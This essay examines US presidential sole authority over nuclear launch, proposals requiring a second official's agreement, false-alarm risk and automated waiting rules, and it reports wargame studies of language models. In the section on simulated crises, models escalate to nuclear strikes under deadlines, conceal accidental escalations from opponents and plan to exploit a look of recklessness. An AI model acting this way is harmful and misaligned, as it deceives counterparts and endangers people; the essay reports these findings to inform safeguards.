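The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began more or less by default. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, traces it to 1945, when Harry Truman's powers as commander-in-chief extended to the new bomb, and adds that it kept the weapons under civilian control. In *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn explain that fear of a surprise Soviet attack then favoured the fastest procedure. They add that no statute limits the president's authority to use nuclear weapons.

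Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the president can dismiss anyone who obstructs a launch, and nobody knows how such a dispute would end. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that a president who ignored a military lawyer's advice that an order was illegal would create a "very interesting constitutional situation".

During the Watergate scandal, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to bring any emergency order from Richard Nixon to him or Henry Kissinger first, although he had no legal authority to intervene. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes, which the chairman has no formal power to do. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes* (2026) reported that nobody had verified the claim and that the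 White House called it false.

### What a second person can check

A second official could check whether an order is authentic, lawful or wise. These checks differ greatly in how well they would protect against a response to a false alarm.

An authenticity check confirms that the president gave the order. It protects against an impostor, a rogue aide or a hacker. It can't catch a false alarm, because an order from a misinformed president is still authentic.

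An official checking whether a response is lawful would apply the law of armed conflict, which allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. An attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, and its military value must outweigh the harm to civilians. Lawyers already review the prepared attack options against these principles. But a retaliatory strike can look lawful to any lawyer who accepts that the incoming attack is real. The legal check would stop a launch on a false alarm only if the lawyer also asked whether the evidence of an incoming attack was good enough.

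An official who judges whether the order is wise can object that the country would lose little by waiting, even if the warning is probably correct. Giving an official this role is the most useful check against a false alarm, and it also takes the most authority away from the president.

### The proposals, clause by clause

The most modest proposal leaves the decision with the president. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) want the defence secretary to certify that the order is valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Either could delegate this. Betts and Waxman worry that officers might comply with a reckless order, but also that they might disobey a proper one because it seems irrational to them. Certification would settle whether to obey in both cases. Singh prefers this version, though he accepts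 that both officials might certify an order they thought unwise.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2019) proposes that two officials, preferably those next in the line of succession, each say yes or no to the president's chosen option. Either could veto it as illegal or unwise, or because the president seemed mentally unfit. The Pentagon's war room would transmit the order only after both had confirmed it.

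The first three people in the presidential line of succession are the vice president, the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The president can't fire any of them, and any two of them include at least one member of Congress.

Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, would require the president, the vice president and the defence secretary all to agree. The vice president is the only other official whom the whole country elects, and would inherit the launch codes if the president died. The defence secretary understands the military consequences and would have to obtain legal advice and share it with the other two. They object to giving the speaker a veto, because the speaker often belongs to the other party and might bargain over the decision. They leave out the attorney general, who has no daily involvement in military affairs. They also reject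 a mere duty to consult as vague and too weak.

In 2016, when Barack Obama was president, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced their bill to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group. The current Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised that strike.

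Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would only require the defence secretary to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first-use strike, that the president's decision was valid and legal. The leaders would have no vote.

None of these bills was close to passing in 2026. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup still listed Markey's bill in committee in July and Peters's in June. Lieu's companion bill in the House was also still in committee in May, according to wtfvote.us, another tracker. Markey also drafted an amendment to add his limit to the annual defence bill for 2026. The Senate rejected a similar amendment by 68 votes to 10 in 1972.

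Moniz and Nunn take a middle position. They would have Congress authorise first use, except in self-defence against an attack that has begun or is imminent. They also want the president to consult senior officials and congressional leaders before responding to an attack if there is time, which depends heavily on the size of the reported attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), two former White House officials, Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, make a similar case for authorisation by Congress, or at least consultation with its leaders. They too would allow an exception for an imminent nuclear attack.

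| Proposal | Who must agree or certify | What they judge | Does it cover launch on warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general | Authenticity and legality | No |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Two officials in the line of succession | Legality, wisdom and the president's fitness | Yes |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defence secretary | Whether to use the weapons | No |
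| Markey and Lieu's bill | Congress | Whether to authorise the strike | Probably, on its wording |
| Peters's bill | Defence secretary | Validity and legality | No |
| Moniz and Nunn | Congress | Whether to authorise the strike | No |

### Most would not stop a launch on a false alarm

Singh borrows a distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver between cases in which the president wakes the military and those in which the military wakes the president. Most reformers worry about a president who wakes the military to start a war, but in a false alarm the military wakes the president.

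Betts and Waxman would suspend the certificates they propose "under conditions of enemy attack". Jonas and McWhorter would let the president decide alone once an attack is under way. In a longer law article, they extend this to chemical and biological attacks, and to conventional attacks that threaten the country's existence. During a convincing false alarm, everyone involved would believe that an attack was under way, so these exemptions would remove the second opinion when the president most needed it.

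Peters's bill is the most explicit. It exempts a "launch-on-warning scenario", which it defines as the detection of a missile on course to hit the United States or an ally. The missile doesn't have to be nuclear, and the exemption isn't limited to strikes on the country that fired it. Read literally, the bill would lift the requirement for a certificate if one conventional missile were heading for a NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Peters concedes in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* that critics who think the exception weakens the bill have a valid point.

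The Union of Concerned Scientists' proposal expressly covers responses to a warning of attack, so it would apply to a false alarm. Two people other than whoever gave the order would have to find the warning convincing.

Markey's bill might also restrict launch on warning, although its supporters present it as a limit on starting a war. It counts any American nuclear strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike". Missiles in flight have not yet struck anything, so a launch on warning would seem to count as first use and need a declaration of war. Whitlark describes the 2019 version as allowing a launch once the president had determined that an enemy had launched an attack, and missiles in flight could meet that condition.

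The new wording of Markey's bill leaves some doubt because it doesn't define "nuclear strike". Peters's bill defines a nuclear attack as one or more detonations on American or allied territory. Pentagon lawyers might argue that under Markey's bill a strike begins at launch. Even under that reading, two officials would have to confirm the attack, which is more than the law requires now. If the sponsors mean to forbid launch on warning, they should say so in the text.

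### Reaching the officials in time

A required official whom nobody can find has the same effect as one who refuses. Suppose that staff can reach each of three people, the president and two named officials, in time with a probability of 0.9, and that these probabilities are independent. The chance of reaching all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73%

and the chance of reaching at least two is

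0.729 + (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.972, or 97%.

The second figure is higher than the 90% chance of reaching the president alone. But it includes the 8% of cases in which the two officials would have to act without the president, which none of the proposals allows while the president is alive and fit for office.

Substitutes are a better remedy. Jonas and McWhorter propose using the deputy defence secretary and the secretary of state if the vice president and the defence secretary are dead, injured or out of contact. If each post has one substitute, the chance of filling it rises from 90% to 99%. With a longer list of six eligible officials, the chance of reaching fewer than two is about 1 in 18,000.

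| People whose agreement the rule requires | Chance of reaching them in time |
|---|---|
| President alone | 90% |
| President and two named officials | 73% |
| President and two officials, each with one substitute | 88% |
| President and any two of six officials | 90% |
| Any two of three people, with or without the president | 97% |

The United States already has much of what it would need to keep a long list of people who could confirm an order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) continuously tracks everyone in the presidential line of succession and can contact them quickly and securely, so that staff in the war room always know who is president. The vice president has a spare satchel of attack options and an identity card that would become active if he or she became president, and others in the line almost certainly have them too. When most of the people in the line gather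 in one place, as for the president's annual address to Congress, one stays elsewhere as the "designated survivor". The Union of Concerned Scientists would use the same system to find two people to confirm an order.

The assumption that officials would become unreachable independently of one another is weak, because most of them work in Washington and depend on the same communications. If there is a 10% chance that one attack or fault cuts off everyone on the list, the chance that nobody can concur is at least 10%, however long the list is. Succession planners need some officials in different cities, on separate networks.

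The Union would also let the president act with one official, or alone, if FEMA could not quickly reach two after a nuclear attack. This fallback keeps an unreachable official from blocking retaliation, but it should apply only after a confirmed detonation. If a warning were enough, a false alarm and a bad telephone line would leave the decision to the president alone.

### Speed and decapitation

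The most obvious objection to requiring other officials' agreement is that a president with eight minutes to decide has no time to find them. The delay depends on whether they are already on the emergency call. Officials who heard the briefing with the president might answer yes or no in seconds, but one who joined late would need to be briefed first.

Even if staff got no answer during a real attack, the loss would be only L, the harm from missing the chance to launch before impact, which the earlier calculation put at a hundredth of the harm from a mistaken launch. With two named officials and no substitutes, staff would fail to reach at least one of them in 19% of attacks, for an average loss of 0.19 L per attack. That loss would equal the harm from one mistaken launch only after more than 500 real attacks. If officials also wrongly rejected true warnings, the average loss would rise to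 at most L per attack. At that maximum, the requirement would have to prevent one mistaken launch for every hundred real attacks to offset the loss.

That reasoning fails if an attack could leave the government unable to give any order. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut it off from its forces. If three named people must all agree, an enemy could block retaliation by killing any one of them. Allowing substitutes reduces this danger, and letting the requirement lapse after a confirmed detonation removes most of it, as long as a lawful president or successor can still reach the forces.

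### Who commands under the constitution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Singh notes that its drafters changed Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war, and omitted an earlier clause under which Congress directed military operations. He infers that only the president may direct military operations. Other scholars think the president commands only where Congress has not given specific instructions. Courts have usually declined to settle such disputes.

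Proposals that interfere least with presidential command are the easiest to defend on constitutional grounds, but they limit the president least. A defence secretary who only certifies that an order is authentic does not share in the decision as a House speaker with a veto would. A law that covered responses to attack would face the greatest difficulty, because even most critics of sole authority accept that a president may answer an attack without asking Congress. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that only the administration can change the policy. A president could do so by executive order, but could also rescind that order in a crisis.

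Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether a statute would bind a president. *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Congress passed a resolution ordering President Trump to end hostilities against Iran, but it did not stop the war. Finucane and Bridgeman, in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), accuse the president of defying Congress and disregarding the constitution's limits on war. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that the administration has responded to other recent defence laws by saying that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power.

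However, people still have to carry out a launch order. Betts and Waxman argue that a law would give officers firm legal grounds for refusing an order that lacked the certificates. The Union's procedure would probably be harder to get around, because the war room's staff would routinely wait for two confirmations and would not have to decide within minutes whether the president was breaking the law.

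### Would concurrence weaken deterrence?

Whitlark, a political scientist, makes the strongest case for leaving launch authority unchanged. She starts from what scholars call the always/never dilemma, that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without authority. She argues that if an enemy thinks a second decision-maker might delay or refuse, it may doubt that the president's order would always be carried out, and take more risks. Allies who rely on American protection may share that doubt and consider building their own nuclear weapons.

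Most of her examples concern Congress, and she argues persuasively that its 535 members would debate slowly and leak secrets. She admits that two cabinet officials would take less time, but still thinks the delay would be unwise, and perhaps unnecessary because lawyers and commanders already take part in planning. She would rather educate and train presidents, and have defence and legal officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

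Whitlark suspects that an inexperienced president under stress may lean towards a nuclear strike, because planners designed the system to launch before enemy warheads landed. Training would help, but it would not remove this danger. A second person with a veto could counter the tendency during the alarm.

Her argument is stronger against a veto over retaliation for an actual nuclear attack, because an enemy might hope that one of three officials would refuse. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that risk, since its rule covers retaliation whenever staff can reach two officials. A better rule would require two officials from a long list to agree to any launch before a detonation is confirmed, and let the president decide alone afterwards. This would preserve the threat of retaliation while requiring agreement when a false alarm could start a war.

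### Will the second person ever say no?

Officials who owe their jobs to the president may simply agree. Singh expects that a concurrence rule could tempt presidents to fill the relevant posts with loyalists, so he proposes that the Senate scrutinize nominees more strictly before confirming them. Andreasen and Lake doubt that the possibility that officers will refuse is a real check on a president willing to fire and replace people.

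In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order, which badly damaged Nixon politically. A president planning a first strike over several days could likewise turn from one official to the next until one complied.

During a missile alarm, a president would hardly have time to dismiss an official, find a replacement and brief that person, so job security matters less for false alarms than for deliberate first use. Deference is a bigger problem, because the official would have minutes to contradict a president, and probably a four-star general, on a subject the official might barely know. The president can't dismiss the president pro tempore of the Senate, but that person is by custom the majority party's longest-serving member,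 is often in their eighties or older, and may have had no nuclear training. Anyone on the list would need to practise beforehand.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at a nuclear site can make each guard less careful, because each expects the others to notice trouble. Managers may also take more risks because they feel better protected, and any added guard could turn out to be a traitor.

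Requiring a second official to agree could bring no benefit if each official relies on the other to catch mistakes. Suppose one official working alone would catch 80% of mistaken launch orders. Two equally careful officials judging independently would catch 96%. If each relied on the other and caught only half, together they would catch 75%, which is worse than one careful official. The pair would do better than that official only if each caught more than about 55%. A president who expected others to catch any mistake might also order a launch more readily.

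No one has measured this for launch decisions, so it is more a reason to design the check carefully than to reject it. Betts and Waxman's plan avoids some of the problem by giving each official a different question, though only one person then checks each answer. Under a scheme with two vetoes, the officials could record their judgement of the warning before they learn the president's decision or each other's answer. They should also have access to the sensor reports.

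### Other countries' rules

Singh places the nuclear states on a scale from centralised to collective control. He puts the United Kingdom near the United States at the centralised end, India and Pakistan among the collective systems, and Russia in between. It is easier to find out a state's formal rules than to know what would happen in an emergency.

Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff are also believed to have briefcases that connect them to the command system. Analysts disagree about whether a valid order needs a code from one of them or they only help to pass it on. If an order does need that code, Russia has a concurrence rule meant to work within minutes.

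In the United Kingdom, the prime minister alone authorises nuclear use. Accounts differ on whether a senior officer who received the instruction could lawfully refuse to pass it on. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, so the prime minister has little reason to act before an attack lands. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents of these letters are secret.

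India's government stated in 2003 that only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. India has also declared that it will not use them first. The council should therefore not have to meet while missiles are in the air, although it might have to meet after an attack has killed some of its members. The government has approved alternative chains of command but has not published them, and outsiders don't know whether a prime minister could act alone.

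Pakistan's prime minister chairs a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs. The authority formally makes decisions collectively, but many analysts believe the army has the final say. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. A missile from India could arrive before the authority could meet. Giving field commanders authority to launch during a war would avoid that delay but leave the decision to fewer people, and it is unclear whether Pakistan's leaders would do this.

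## How AI models behave in simulated crises with deadlines

The US government already uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan for crises and suggest courses of action, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). Officials who might consult such a model about a warning, or let it respond to alerts automatically, would want to know whether more time makes it more cautious. The closest evidence comes from games in which models lead countries through an imaginary crisis.

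Rivera and colleagues ran an early crisis simulation in 2024. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight countries over fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. These models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

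### A tournament with and without deadlines

Payne (2026, *AI Arms and Influence*) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, running from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each action a number for scoring: 0 for returning to the starting positions, 80 for a major conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

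The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
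| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines hardly changed Claude's average action, even though it won fewer games with them. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one, so most of its decline came from a change in how GPT-5.2 played. The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

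GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of the game against itself) and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The win rates are weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time.

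Deadlines therefore coincided with much more escalation by one of the three models, GPT-5.2, which rose to roughly the level of the other two. Over the whole tournament, Claude escalated to a limited strike or higher in 86% of its appearances and Gemini in 79%.

Those percentages are easy to misread because the ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat still counts as having passed the level of a limited strike. Each model also has many chances to escalate during a game. Of roughly 650 moves in the tournament, Payne lists 28 at that level or higher that were followed by another turn. But the models were not cautious by ordinary standards. None of them chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when losing badly.

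Three moves led to all-out nuclear war, all in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war.

### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario, because he used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines. The games without deadlines were about an alliance or a shift in the balance of power. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models read that their country's survival was at stake. According to one of these, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished preparing its own strike. A model that launched after reading this may have been following that advice.

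The timing of the nuclear wars is also evidence against the deadline being the main cause. Two of the three came on the fourth and fifth turns of that scenario, which allowed fifteen. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. The deadline could still have affected the models before the last turn, since they knew about it from the start.

The best evidence for an effect of the deadline itself comes from a scenario about mining rights, which did not mention nuclear weapons or national survival. Its stated rule was that whoever held more territory after fifteen turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 reached or passed the level of a limited strike in both of its games. On the final turn of one, it was behind and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which he did not enforce the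 deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds are closer to a fair comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

Even in the mining scenario, the deadline both limited time and imposed an extreme loss for failing to act by the fifteenth turn. L (the loss from waiting) in the earlier decision rule would therefore be large, so GPT-5.2 may simply have responded to the higher stakes. A government with submarines at sea loses far less by letting a deadline pass.

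The deadline did not reduce the models' time to think. A model went through the same steps on its last turn as on its first, with the same opportunity to reason, but it had no further turn in which to recover. None of these games reproduced a president's shortage of time to examine the evidence.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a fixed limit, though he notes that outsiders can't verify this. He recommends testing a model's safety both with and without time limits. This is sensible whatever caused the change, because GPT-5.2 would have seemed much more restrained in the open-ended games alone than it was under deadlines. The results apply to these three models, and their developers have since released newer ones.

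### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne's simulation also tested how models deal with inadvertent escalation. Whenever a model chose a public hint about using nuclear weapons, or any action higher on the ladder, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The probability depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident, while the opponent saw the action and had to guess the reason.

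Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider explaining these accidents in their public statements, but none ever told an opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some instead planned to exploit the impression of recklessness. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity.

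Models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. This criticism seems too harsh for models playing against Claude. In the middle of the escalation ladder, Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time, while an accident had at most a 15% chance on any move, so an opponent that assumed Claude had acted deliberately would usually have been right. The criticism is fairer for opponents of GPT-5.2, which clearly exceeded its announcements on only about 10% of its moves.

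A pause after an accident helps if the side responsible uses it to explain what happened and the other side believes the explanation. The models in these games could have sent such an explanation on any turn, but they did not. However, the rules rewarded them for gaining territory, not for avoiding war, so a model with different instructions might well have sent one.

### The same question, five times

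Single questions resemble a crisis less than a long game does, but they are much easier to repeat. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 76 of them about escalation. They varied some of the wording and the country that the model was advising, then gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, which was also in the tournament, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer relatives of the tournament's other two models.

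In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

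GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, although it had reached at least the level of a limited strike in every deadline game of the tournament. The contrast shows how much a model's behavior in a simulated crisis depends on the rules. In the benchmark, the model gave advice on a single situation, and its advice had no consequences. It played the tournament to win, against an opponent that was also escalating and under rules that rewarded the more extreme action. Neither result reliably predicts how the model would behave in a real crisis.

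The answers also varied between runs. When a model received the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

To test the effect of wording, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some of the prompts. One described the situation as a threat to the country's survival, and the other raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was large and strategic, the share of nuclear recommendations rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. With a smaller, tactical strike, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

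Which country the model was advising affected its answers more than these sentences did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of their answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

The main test did not let models ask for more information, which is the choice that matters most after an uncertain warning. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and invited the models to propose an alternative. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers to escalation scenarios. Across all topics, their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Some models might therefore choose to wait if they could, but the follow-up was too small to show how often.

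### Asking a model to think again

Elbaum and Panter tested instructions meant to make a model more cautious. They repeated the 2024 game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each country's actions on a scale from −2 (for steps such as opening peace talks) to 60 (for a nuclear attack). They ran each version of the game ten times.

For two of their changes, they asked the model to write down private thoughts before it acted. One had it balance the country's objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted reaction, and the other had it consider ways to de-escalate. They also tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and adding a short summary of research on escalation.

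| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

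Asking the models to reflect on de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across the ten original games. Countries still became more aggressive as the game went on, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

This is the best support among these studies for asking a model to reconsider. But asking for a balanced assessment had only half the effect of asking the model to think about de-escalation, and Elbaum and Panter report statistical significance only for the de-escalation request. Much of the improvement may have come from telling the model which kind of answer to favour. That could still be worthwhile where a mistaken response would do far more harm than a late one, as with a nuclear launch. The result does not show that the model became better at telling a false alarm from a real attack, and the same instruction might make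 it hold back in both cases.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more readily than others. However, a model that escalates readily also has the most room to improve, and in the benchmark the same added sentences affected some models and not others. Ten games per version with one model are too few to settle the policy question.

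The tournament gives reason to doubt that reflection is enough to prevent escalation. On every turn, its models assessed the situation and their own weaknesses, and had to explain how each action fitted their forecast. In a game against itself, Claude noted that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Payne ran no games without these steps, so the models might have escalated even more if they had skipped them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve models in which enhanced reasoning also did not prevent catastrophic choices.

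### Testing a delay with the same false alarm

None of these studies shows that extra time makes a model respond more safely to an apparent warning, because none tested the same warning with different response times. Somewhat better evidence supports asking a model to reconsider, but that evidence comes from a small model in a game that began with no attack or warning.

The tournament's first-strike scenario came closest to a warning of attack. In it, a leader learned that intelligence agencies had high confidence in an imminent nuclear attack by the opponent. Playing against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn four. Models can therefore respond very differently to similar warnings, but the scenario included no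 second sensor to consult and no later report on whether the intelligence was right.

A better experiment could borrow its structure from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which gave nine models the same history of nine rounds of escalation and asked each for one final decision. Only the language of the prompt changed, so any consistent difference had to come from the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

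Researchers could keep the warning identical in the same way and vary what happens before the model's final answer:

| Condition | What the model receives | What a comparison with the immediate answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The warning | |
| Request to reconsider | The warning, then a request to check its first answer | Whether a second look helps |
| Wait without news | The warning, then the same data again some minutes later | Whether delay alone helps |
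| Wait with news | The warning, then a report from a second sensor | Whether delay with new evidence helps |

A delay that brings no new information might make no difference to a language model's decision. In four minutes, a person may calm down or notice something they had missed, but a model does no reasoning between two requests unless its software keeps it running. The model might still change its answer by chance, because identical prompts often produced different answers in the benchmark. Researchers would need to repeat each condition many times to tell a real improvement from this random variation.

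The experiment would also have to include scenarios in which the attack is real, because otherwise a model that never responded would get a perfect score. For each condition, researchers should report how often the model responded to a false alarm and how often it failed to respond to a real attack. A delay that reduced responses to false alarms without increasing missed attacks would be a clear improvement.

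Testing whether a delay changes how often a model responds to false alarms would take far more trials than the tournament's 21 games. Suppose a model responds to 10% of false alarms when it must answer immediately and to 5% after a delay. Researchers would need about 430 false alarms in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. That is practical if each trial is a single decision, since the benchmark collected hundreds of thousands of decisions. The false alarms should come from many different scenarios, because 430 answers to one scenario would mostly show how the model handles that scenario.

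## Waiting rules for automated responses

An automated response is an action that software starts without a human decision about the particular alert that triggered it. Software can respond within a fraction of a second, before any person has looked at the alert, so designers must build any time for checking into the system in advance. They can do this with a waiting rule, which forbids a response until a set time has passed or a set event has occurred.

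Whoever writes a waiting rule must decide which responses it covers, how long the delay lasts, what may shorten it, who may cancel the response, and what the software does when the timer expires. Each decision should depend on how much harm the response would do if the alert were false.

### Four classes of response

A single delay for every response would work badly, because ten minutes is much too long to wait before saving a log file and much too short before firing a missile. The harm from a mistaken response depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse it and how much it affects people outside the organisation that starts it.

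| Response | Delay | What may shorten it | Who may cancel it | When the timer expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording evidence and calling staff | None | | Nobody | |
| Isolating one's own network | None | | The engineer on duty | After four hours the isolation continues, and the software calls a second engineer |
| Moving forces | Ten minutes | Confirmation from an independent source | Any commander on duty | The proposal lapses unless a commander has approved it |
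| Striking back | At least three days, and until investigators have identified the attacker | Nothing | Any official whose approval the rule requires | The proposal lapses unless every required official has approved it |

These times are illustrative and suit a cyberattack. For a missile warning, the wait before striking back could last until a detonation is confirmed.

Some responses belong in a stricter class than they first seem to. Wiping an infected server affects only its owner, but it is irreversible and may destroy evidence that would identify the attacker. Disconnecting a hospital is reversible, but it could hurt patients within minutes. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so breaking into the computer that an attack seems to come from may target a third party, even if it looks like self-defence. Designers should classify a response by its worst feature, so wiping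 a server or disconnecting a hospital would need a person's approval, and breaking into someone else's computer would count as striking back.

As with missile warnings, only evidence from an independent source should shorten a delay. A high confidence score from the software that proposed the response does not count, because it is not independent. The delay should start when the alert reaches someone who can check it. Otherwise, a ten-minute delay could run out while the duty officer is asleep, before anyone has had time to check the alert.

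If an AI model proposes the responses, a separate program should run the timer and control the equipment. In the simulated crises, changing the wording of a model's instructions could change its choices, so telling it to wait is a weak safeguard. A timer needs only a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can test thoroughly. The Iranian crew that shot down flight 752 had orders not to fire without approval, but their launcher could fire without it.

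### If nobody answers

Designers can choose between two defaults for what happens when a delay ends. Under "act unless stopped", the software responds if nobody has cancelled the response. Under "do nothing unless approved", it responds only if someone with authority has agreed.

Suppose that a supervisor is absent for 10% of alerts and, when present, judges 90% of them correctly, whether they are real or false.

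| Default | Mistaken responses per 100 false alarms | Missed responses per 100 real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless stopped | 19 | 9 |
| Do nothing unless approved | 9 | 19 |

Under "act unless stopped", the software responds to the ten false alarms that nobody sees and to nine more that the supervisor wrongly lets through. Requiring approval prevents the first ten of these errors, but the software then fails to respond to ten real attacks. Both defaults produce the same number of errors here, so the choice depends on which error does more harm. "Act unless stopped" is better for isolating a network, where a mistake interrupts service for a few hours. A strike should always need approval, because a mistaken one is so much worse than a late one.

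The difference grows if the supervisor is away all night. "Act unless stopped" then leads to a response to every false alarm, and a longer delay doesn't help because nobody is there to stop the response. "Do nothing unless approved" prevents all of these responses. It also prevents a response if the fault that caused the false alarm has cut the supervisor's communication line, since a broken line can't carry an approval.

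Neither default protects against a supervisor who is present but inattentive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. If it led the supervisor to accept 80% of false alarms instead of 10%, the approval rule would allow 72 mistaken responses per 100 false alarms instead of nine.

### Perimeter

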